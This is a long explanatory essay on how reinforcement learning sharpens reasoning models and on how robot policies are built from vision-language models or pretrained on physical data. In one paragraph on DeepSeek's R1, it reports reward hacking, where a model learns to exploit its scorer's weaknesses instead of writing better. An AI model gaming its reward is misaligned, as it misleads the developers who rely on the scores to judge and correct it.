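Making each step more reliable can also give a model a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5). If training raises each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time. LeCun multiplied probabilities in the same way to argue that long answers must fail.

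If each attempt has a 0.24 per cent chance of success, the pass@k formula gives a 27 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. By Yue's measure, the base model could therefore probably already solve the problem, although Wang and colleagues treat this case as practically impossible and expect no successes in 128 attempts. Their argument works better with ten steps. The chance per attempt then rises from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35, so a problem the model would almost certainly fail to solve in 1,024 attempts becomes one it would probably solve within 64.

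Their experiment supports the idea. They trained models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on unseen problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. Some individual skills got worse, though, because training rewarded the average score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which training changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. The model can solve more problems if a rare but useful strategy becomes common, and fewer if that strategy disappears.

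In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the largest model in these studies, a trillion-parameter base model built by the Chinese company Ant Group. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems that had been out of its range. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, so the model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve. They conclude that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit, because reinforcement learning can't invent a mathematical technique that the pretraining data lacked. The plateau is consistent with that, but it could also reflect the choice of training problems or test questions. They didn't remove a technique from the pretraining data to see whether the model could rediscover it.

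Examples from a stronger model can help reinforcement learning extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues identified problems that their models failed to solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems, which gave it a first success to build on, and then applied reinforcement learning to a larger set. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

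Full distillation, or fine-tuning on many solutions from a stronger model, can add even more. Yue and colleagues found that it did expand the range of problems a model could solve. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists the company's own comparison on a base model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning on R1's solutions brought it to 72.6 per cent. Børnich's slogan gives little reason to expect this result. But R1 had acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, so the gain from fine-tuning still depended partly on reinforcement learning.

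In mathematics, reinforcement learning has mostly made existing abilities reliable. It can also combine them to solve longer problems that the base model had almost no chance of solving. There is little evidence that it can add a basic ability that neither pretraining nor a teacher provided.

### What the extra tokens do

Models trained this way usually write out much more reasoning before they answer. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as its score rose. Longer reasoning can help a model break a problem into steps, as in the experiment with invented facts, and it gives the model a chance to notice a mistake.

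Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Tang and colleagues found that their model's answers kept getting longer even on easy problems it already solved on the first attempt. When they doubled the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000, a smaller model wrote answers nearly twice as long but improved only slightly. By contrast, reinforcement learning in Yang's own training run halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each answer. The model's accuracy didn't change on problems it could finish both before and after training.

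Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the gain from reinforcement learning. Their base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 10.0 per cent of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model generate solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet the combination scored 18.4 per cent, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain.

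Part of the gain came from the first word of the response. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, presumably because this opening leads the model to work through the problem rather than answer immediately. The trained model's later word choices contributed more, and inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce their effect.

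The result suggests that the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but made poor choices at a few important points. It doesn't show that better choices are easy to learn, since the combined system had to consult the trained model at every token. Changing a well-chosen 4 per cent of tokens can also alter all the text generated after them, and the combined system's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

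### Chollet's puzzles

Competition mathematics is a poor test of what pretraining can do alone, because the web contains so much of it. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, proposed a different test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

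His test is now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as "extend every red line until it hits a wall", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that people learn in early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because each puzzle has a different rule, memorising solutions to other puzzles shouldn't help much. If scaling pretraining produced a general ability to learn, scores should have risen quickly as models grew.

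Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle test rose slowly from one GPT model to the next. On the first version, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent and GPT-4o about 5 per cent. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's big step in pretraining, scored about 10 per cent, and less than 1 per cent on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored about 53 per cent on the first version at its medium setting. GPT-4.5 was probably the larger model, since OpenAI charged several times as much per token for it. This is the clearest public comparison between more pretraining and the newer methods, and the model trained with the newer methods scored far higher. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained a preview version of o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles.

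Reasoning models have since gone much further:

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The 95.0 per cent comes from OpenAI's own table. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the test, measured the ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

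By Chollet's definition, a high score means less if developers have trained on similar puzzles. Developers can generate such puzzles in bulk and check the answers automatically, so the puzzles are well suited to reinforcement learning. In its review of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that a Gemini 3 model had used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation took this as evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A model can also score well without general ability. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 45 per cent on the first version of ARC and 8 per cent on the second from a network with only 7 million parameters. She had trained it from scratch on puzzles of this kind, and it could do nothing else.

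ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for, since each game has its own rules and the player has to explore. But even there, the score depends partly on the software used to run the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The improvement came from better record-keeping, without any change to the model's weights.

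These results show that pretraining alone, at the scale of GPT-4.5, didn't produce the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, while pretraining followed by reinforcement learning and long reasoning did. They don't show which of the three was responsible, because every general-purpose model with a high score started from a pretrained one, and no company has published a version of such a model with one of the three removed. Being a "reasoning model" doesn't explain much by itself either, since Claude Opus 4.6 is also one, and it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 only six months before Astra's result.

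A comparison by Tang and colleagues suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other, at least in mathematics. They gave the same reinforcement learning to two base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The larger model reached 89 per cent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one had reached only 72 per cent after 5,200. Defenders of scaling could fairly say that the reinforcement learning worked so well because of the pretraining. Critics could reply, also correctly, that neither base model would have scored nearly as high without reinforcement learning. These points are compatible with each other, but not with the claim that one stage is sufficient.

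### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the scaling approach, said in Fortune in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (*The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus 2025). He expected the newer methods behind reasoning models to disappoint too. He attributed their success to the fact that everyone was demonstrating them on mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data. He thought they were unlikely to work well in "the open-ended real world".

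DeepSeek reported a problem of this kind. It had no reliable program to check answers for tasks such as writing, so it used a second model to score them. Over long training runs, the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of writing better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. R1 still improved from 62 to 88 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model chooses the better of two answers. But the answer the judge prefers may not be correct, and the judge can have weaknesses of its own.

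Marcus's objection has held up poorly as a description of where the gains would appear, because there have also been enormous gains on ARC's puzzles and games, which are neither mathematics nor programming. Practice in one field can also help in another. Of the 20 models, 16 had starting models that nearly always finished within the training limit. Yang found that all 16 gave more reliable answers to physics problems, although they had trained mainly on mathematics. The average improvement was modest, at about three percentage points. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports cases of negative transfer, in which training improved a model in the domain it trained on but made it worse at other tasks.

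His reason has held up better than his prediction. Physics problems have known answers, an ARC game shows whether the player has won, and Tang and colleagues tested their trillion-parameter model on seven sets of mathematics problems. None of these 2026 results shows a comparable gain on work that nobody can score reliably, such as judging whether a research question is worth asking. Experts can assess such work only slowly, and they often disagree.

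Many tasks besides mathematics and code can be checked, though. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, for example. The main obstacle to reinforcement learning there is that the robot first has to succeed now and then, which depends on what its earlier training has taught it.

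## Robot policies made by fine-tuning vision-language models

Many robot developers get that first success from a vision-language-action model (VLA). They make it by training a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text, on robot recordings. This is the method Børnich criticises. A policy is any program that chooses a robot's actions.

### From camera image to motor command

*π0* (2024) describes an influential VLA of the same name built by Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. The company started with a VLM of 3 billion parameters and attached a smaller, randomly initialized network called the action expert. It trained the two together on robot recordings covering many tasks, then fine-tuned the result on high-quality demonstrations of one difficult task, such as folding laundry. The company calls the training on robot recordings pretraining, although the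 VLM had already been pretrained on web data.

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put a spoon in a bin:

1. The cameras take pictures. A vision encoder, the part of the VLM that processes images, cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. The instruction becomes text tokens.
2. The VLM processes patches and words together, so its activations can link the word "spoon" to the patches that show one.
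3. The action expert reads these activations and the robot's current joint angles. It then generates a chunk of commands covering, say, the next second. At 50 commands per second and seven numbers per arm, that makes 700 numbers.
4. The motors carry out the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

The action expert generates its numbers by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method described earlier. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ω:

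noisy chunk = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ is between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the real commands). The network learns to predict the difference ω − a. If the demonstrator turned a joint to 10 degrees, the random number is 60 and τ is 0.5, the network receives 35 and should predict 50. When controlling the robot, it starts from pure noise and subtracts its predicted difference in small steps. With perfect predictions, ten steps of 5 would take the joint setting from 60 to 10.

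On a desktop graphics card, π0 needs 73 milliseconds per chunk, according to a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

### RT-2 and π0

Earlier VLAs had no action expert. Google DeepMind's RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the term VLA, divided the range of each movement into bins and gave every bin a token, so it could output movements the same way it output words. It trained on about 130,000 episodes recorded on a single type of robot, mixed with questions about web images. RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for handling cloth.

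In 2024 OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 after training on 970,000 episodes from many kinds of robot. π0, released that October, was trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings and used the faster action expert. Kadam and Parsa describe flow matching as the current default in leading systems.

### What web pretraining gives a robot

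Physical Intelligence reported that, on five tasks, π0 scored more than twice as high as a version without VLM pretraining. But that version had about a seventh as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training identical networks from pretrained and from random weights. They tested a policy built on PaliGemma (the VLM behind π0) in Calvin, a simulated tabletop test where a robot attempts five tasks in a row. The policy completed 3.5 tasks on average with pretraining and 1.1 without it. Web pretraining therefore helps a robot act, even though the web contains no motor commands.

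Web data seems to help most with recognising things. In tests of π0.5, a successor to π0, it mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and Kadam and Parsa note that its effect on overall task success wasn't statistically significant. The web contains much less information about contact and force. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

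If the VLM already represented movement well enough, developers could freeze it and train only the action expert. When Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study from the same company, the robot's score fell as low as zero. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to vision. Freezing PaliGemma's vision encoder cut its Calvin result from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, while freezing its word embeddings had little effect.

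The encoder's main problem was apparently a lack of information about action, rather than unfamiliarity with simulated images after training on photographs. To check this, the researchers first trained a VLM to predict recorded robot actions from real camera images. They then froze its encoder, trained the policy and tested it in SimplerEnv, another simulator. Success rose from 27.6 to 45.7 per cent, but only to 28.0 per cent when they also kept the encoder frozen during the action-prediction stage. This supports 1X's complaint that web pretraining rewards recognising what is in a picture, but it also shows that later training can supply some of the missing information.

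The study found a clear link between a VLM's general question-answering ability and robot control in the Calvin simulator, but none in the other two simulators. If robots depend on their VLMs, a better VLM might be expected to improve control in all three.

| VLM | Parameters of the policy | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.1 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
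| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.1 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.0 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.1 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

KosMos-2 was the smallest model and did worst on Calvin, but it had the highest score on SimplerEnv. Extra training in pointing at objects or judging distances made the VLMs better at those tasks but didn't improve control on Calvin. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, so they had no obvious interest in finding that a stronger VLM often doesn't improve robot control.

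Small gaps in the table mean little, because each SimplerEnv score rests on 96 attempts and one point is about one attempt. The policies also received only a single camera view, with no information about joint positions, and were not tested on a physical robot. Even so, the results make it doubtful that robots will improve automatically as general-purpose VLMs improve.

### The robot olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household chores that are easy for people and very hard for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported trying to solve them by fine-tuning its latest model, based on π0.6. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data.

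The robot completed the gold task in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It completed the silver task in the other two, turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The gold tasks in those two events were physically impossible for it, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve of a dress shirt and it could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules didn't allow.

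Across the tasks, the fine-tuned policies succeeded 52 per cent of the time and completed 72 per cent of the work on average. The company also fine-tuned a standard VLM that had no robot pretraining. It never succeeded and completed 9 per cent of the work on average.

Børnich and Sinha could cite the baseline, a model trained only on web data, which learned almost nothing useful from a few hours of demonstrations. Fine-tuning on a similarly small amount of data worked well once the model had been broadly trained to control robots. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a robot a new chore if it can already grip, push and let go.

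However, the comparison doesn't support Sinha's "from step zero" claim, because π0.6, the successful model, also began as a VLM and received its robot data late. If fine-tuning includes everything after web pretraining, π0.6 was itself fine-tuned, first on a large dataset and then on a small one. Kadam and Parsa quote "tens of thousands of hours" of data for a closely related version, so the baseline was trained on only a tiny fraction as much robot data and may have failed for that reason, whatever the timing. Testing the effect of timing would require a third model trained on the same recordings from the start of pretraining, which the company didn't build.

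This is still the most direct public test of the slogan, since an outsider chose the tasks. But the company ran the baseline itself, didn't report the number of trials, and cites no independent replication. It also admits that the policies were often inconsistent and that it hadn't done everything it could to raise their success rate.

### When robot training damages the VLM

Robot training can make a vision-language model lose some of the language understanding it learned from web data. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. Driess and colleagues attribute this loss to the new action expert, which starts with random weights and makes poor predictions early on, so the gradients it sends back disrupt the VLM.

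They propose knowledge insulation, in which the action expert can read the VLM's activations but can't change its weights. The VLM learns about movement separately, by predicting actions written as tokens:

total loss = −Σ ln p(correct token) + (predicted difference − true difference)²

The first loss term covers text and action tokens and trains the VLM. The second is the flow-matching error and trains only the action expert. The developers also mix ordinary pictures and captions into the training data, a form of replay.

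In the company's tests, the insulated model followed instructions better and learned faster. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, where the new model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each plus or minus 0.09. Mixed training was especially useful for handling objects that weren't in the robot data. The researchers say the insulated model still sometimes fails to follow instructions, probably because certain scenes and actions always occur together in the training data.

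*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from mixed training. A Qwen3-VL model's score on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in a picture, fell from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent after robot training. The score still fell severely when an equal amount of general data was mixed in.

A score near zero is odd, because random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers in words, but it may still have been able to recognise objects. This may also explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Driess and colleagues measured whether a robot followed instructions, and their VLM kept producing tokens throughout training. Yu and colleagues measured whether the model could still answer questions, which a robot doesn't need to do to put away a spoon.

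Yu and colleagues' remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the VLM alongside the one being trained, so the robot can still use the original. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 52.5 to 58.4 per cent. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, try to change the VLM less during training. They describe movements in ordinary words, which resemble the pretraining data more closely, so they can train the model with LoRA alone. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) repairs the damage afterwards by merging the weights of the original VLM and the finished VLA, with no further training.

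### When the camera moves

High benchmark scores have hidden another weakness. Many VLAs succeed more than 95 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction or the lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) ran the same test on a newer VLA, ABot-M0.

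| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting position | Wording | Lighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 94.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT, an improved way of fine-tuning OpenVLA, seems to cope well with reworded instructions because it ignores them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

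In the standard LIBERO benchmark, the image often reveals the task, so a model can copy the demonstrations without learning to follow the instructions. It can also memorise where objects are. Kadam and Parsa report that on a separate test, LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA fell from above 90 per cent to zero when objects were moved slightly.

Later models do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 84.6 per cent for π0.5 and 71.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports beating earlier models after training only on standard LIBERO, so developers can reduce the weakness without training on the altered scenes. Camera changes remain difficult for both VLAs and other kinds of model. The world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8 per cent overall but 60.9 per cent with the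 camera moved.

Developers can also learn little about robot pretraining from LIBERO. SimVLA, a small model made by fine-tuning a VLM with no robot pretraining, scored 98.6 per cent on it. The same procedure failed at every task in the robot olympics. The olympics result is better evidence about real chores, because the olympics tasks involved contact with keys, cloth and grease that a robot can't handle by repeating a memorised movement.

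### The case for continuing with VLAs

Defenders of fine-tuning can point first to its low cost. VLA-Adapter, a half-billion-parameter model, trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa. A developer who fine-tunes starts with a model that can already recognise thousands of objects and read instructions, and pays only to teach it movement. Including robot data from the first stage would mean paying to repeat the web pretraining too.

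Additional training on robot data, between web pretraining and fine-tuning on the final task, may also close part of the gap. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests this with VLAct, a VLM trained further on public recordings from many robots. During this stage, its developers froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers, and mixed in image captions. They unfroze everything for the final fine-tuning. They also trained with three kinds of action module at once, because a VLM trained with only one kind worked badly when they later attached another.

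Switching to the VLAct weights raised success by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points while the final data, action module and training budget stayed the same. On a simulated humanoid not seen in the robot-training stage, VLAct reached 49.5 per cent success with a fifth of the available demonstrations, compared with 47.6 per cent for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 with all of them.

These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that robot data added late in training can prepare a VLM for new tasks and new robot bodies if the developer preserves the model's existing abilities. Success rates can still be very low. On RoboDojo, a newer simulated benchmark, VLAct succeeded in only 7.6 per cent of attempts, though that ranked sixth among 35 policies.

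## Robot models pretrained on physical interaction

Robotics developers adopted image-and-text pretraining because they had too little data of robots at work. Generalist AI, an American company that trains models for robots, thinks it now has enough physical data to pretrain on that instead. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of object handling in homes, warehouses and workplaces, about 27 times the hours of robot recordings used to train π0.

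People made these recordings with wearable grippers that the company calls "data hands", according to Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*. The grippers record their own movements as well as camera footage. Unlike ordinary web video, each recording therefore contains actions for a model to predict.

### Models that stopped improving

Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next action in a long task held out of training. The 1-billion-parameter models stopped improving early, while the larger ones kept improving as pretraining continued. Generalist calls the plateau ossification and the difference between the sizes a phase transition. Researchers had previously seen ossification only in language models with around 10 million parameters, so Generalist suggests that physical common sense needs more computing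 power than abstract reasoning.

Three model sizes are limited evidence for a threshold. The Chinchilla formula also predicts that a small model will level off, because more data doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model's size. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold exists. Still, it could lead a laboratory that tests physical pretraining on a 1-billion-parameter model to conclude wrongly that more data doesn't help.

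The company then took models pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16. In blind comparisons on real robots, it also raised the average success rate of models fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task data. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so the gains were not just due to the same rooms appearing in both datasets.

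The best models, which reached 99 per cent on some tasks, used all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data. Pretraining made fine-tuning more effective, but a hundred times more fine-tuning data still helped.

### How much data halves the error

Generalist fitted a scaling law to these results, for a fixed amount of fine-tuning:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

- L is the error in predicting the next action on the task after fine-tuning.
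- D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded action sequences.
- D_c is a constant, the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1.
- α determines how quickly the error falls as data is added.

Multiplying the data by k divides the error by k^α. To halve the error, k^α must equal 2, so

k = 2^(1/α).

A straight line on a scaling chart can represent very different data requirements, depending on the exponent. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if the exponent is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1. (Both exponents are illustrations, not Generalist's values.) Starting from 270,000 hours, the total would be about 1.1 million hours in the first case and 276 million in the second. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was collecting in late 2025, gathering the extra data would take about a year and a half or more than 500 years.

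Unlike the Chinchilla law, this formula has no floor on the error, so it implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. That can't be right, because two people rarely pick up the same cup in exactly the same way. Generalist uses the formula to predict results at a billion action sequences, and the missing floor matters more the further it extrapolates.

The bigger limitation is that L measures action error. A company can use the law to estimate how closely a model will match recorded hand movements while sorting clothes, but not to predict whether a robot will get the shirt onto the hanger, let alone whether it can do a task that nobody fine-tuned it for. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a controller got worse at its task while its prediction error was still falling.

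Generalist's comparison of eight pretraining datasets also suggests that prediction error isn't the only measure that matters. One mixture from a data supplier gave the worst prediction error on dexterous tasks but the second-best score on reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for proposing actions unlike the demonstrator's. Generalist thinks that models with this combination retain a wider range of possible actions and may be better starting points for reinforcement learning. It also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume, which is the only property of the data in the formula.

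### GEN-1 and the hour of robot data

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of pretraining data. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
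| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns better measure the effect of pretraining, because they compare the same kind of model with and without it. The step from 64 to 99 per cent is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. Generalist calls GEN-1 a system rather than just a model.

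Generalist's averages cover only these three tasks, which it chose itself, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 per cent on everything the company has tried. It also reports long unbroken runs, including 1,800 rounds of packing blocks and 100 of packing phones. The block-packing run is impressive, but the phone-packing run is compatible with a slightly lower success rate, since a robot that succeeds 97 per cent of the time would still manage 100 in a row about one time in twenty. Generalist made all these measurements itself and doesn't cite anyone outside the company who has repeated them.

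GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 each took about 34 on identical boxes. It could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task, which Generalist attributes partly to learning from experience. Reinforcement learning is designed to produce this kind of improvement, which is hard to explain by imitation.

GEN-1 comes closest to a public trial of Sinha's advice to include the most important data "from step zero". Generalist (2026) says it trained about 99 per cent of the model's parameters from scratch instead of starting from an existing image-and-text model. The company, whose staff include some of the inventors of VLAs, regards both vision-language and video training as a "crutch" for developers short of physical data. On this view, the results for VLAs show what helps when robot data is scarce, and the advantage of web pretraining should shrink as physical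 data accumulates.

Generalist also claims that, with enough data and computing power, training from scratch always works better than starting from a pretrained model. Testing that would require training a second GEN-1 on the same half a million hours, starting from a vision-language model, and Generalist hasn't published such a comparison. Web pretraining helped a lot in the VLM4VLA experiments, but they used far less robot data, so they don't contradict the claim.

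GEN-1 also fits Børnich's slogan less well than it first appears to. It was pretrained on physical experience, but its pretraining data included nothing from robots, and neither did GEN-0's. The company then fine-tuned the model for each task on only about an hour of robot data. The model had to adapt to the robot and the task at the same time, so fine-tuning can teach more than style.

Generalist has since tried to do without even that hour. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes GEN-1.5, the model the company released in August 2026. A person demonstrates a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, using a pair of hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's weights. In another demonstration, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush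 with a banana, and the robot used the banana in the same way. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

Ted Xiao, who formerly worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called learning a new task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and called GEN-1.5 the best result so far. Generalist describes it more modestly, comparing the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. A robot can't learn grasping from a few seconds of video, so the skill must come from pretraining, and the demonstration mainly shows the robot which skill to use.

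### Toyota's blind trials

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the LBM team at Toyota Research Institute tested how much broad robot training helps. They pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, from more than 500 tasks of their own and from public datasets, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The people scoring the robot didn't know which model they were watching.

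In 1,800 real-world trials, evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Before each trial, they matched the objects' positions to a reference image. Each policy normally got 50 attempts at each real task and 200 at each simulated one. The institute was testing its own models, but these precautions remove several ways a team can unintentionally favour its own work.

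Models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did better overall than models trained from scratch, both on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones. The benefit was clearest when the researchers altered the scene. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten in altered scenes.

The new tasks included installing a bicycle brake rotor and cutting an apple into slices. In simulation, a pretrained model needed less than 30 per cent as much task data to match a policy trained from scratch. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never completed the task. Even the pretrained models had low success rates on the hardest tasks, so much of their advantage came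 from completing more steps before failing.

The pretrained model did much worse without fine-tuning. On tasks it had already seen, it did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse on real robots under normal conditions. This may be partly because the team had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly, an error it discovered after the tests. With the data available, though, pretraining made fine-tuning more efficient and robust but did not replace it.

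The team also varied the amount of pretraining data. When it fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the task data, each larger pretraining set gave significantly better results in simulation. With plenty of task data, less pretraining might be enough. This agrees with GEN-0's results, on a much smaller scale. The statistics account for chance variation between trials but not between training runs, and retraining a model from a different random start could also change its score.

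### Running without task-specific fine-tuning

Physical Intelligence got better results without fine-tuning by training its π0.5 model on many kinds of data, including data from several types of robot and from the web. According to Kadam and Parsa, the company removed parts of this mixture and found that data from other robots and other environments was important for working in homes the robot had never visited.

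*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (April 2026), describes a later model with about 5 billion parameters. They started from a vision-language model and trained it on demonstrations from many robots, video that people filmed while doing chores, web data, and recordings of earlier models' attempts at tasks, including failures.

Imitating all of this data directly would teach the robot both good and bad habits. Annotators therefore scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the model's instructions included these labels and the recording's length. When the robot works, the instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. This is the method of asking a model for the best work in its data, applied to robots.

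Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of their demonstrations or all of them. For each of these four datasets, they trained one model with labels and one without. Adding the weaker demonstrations improved the models trained with labels but could make those trained without labels worse.

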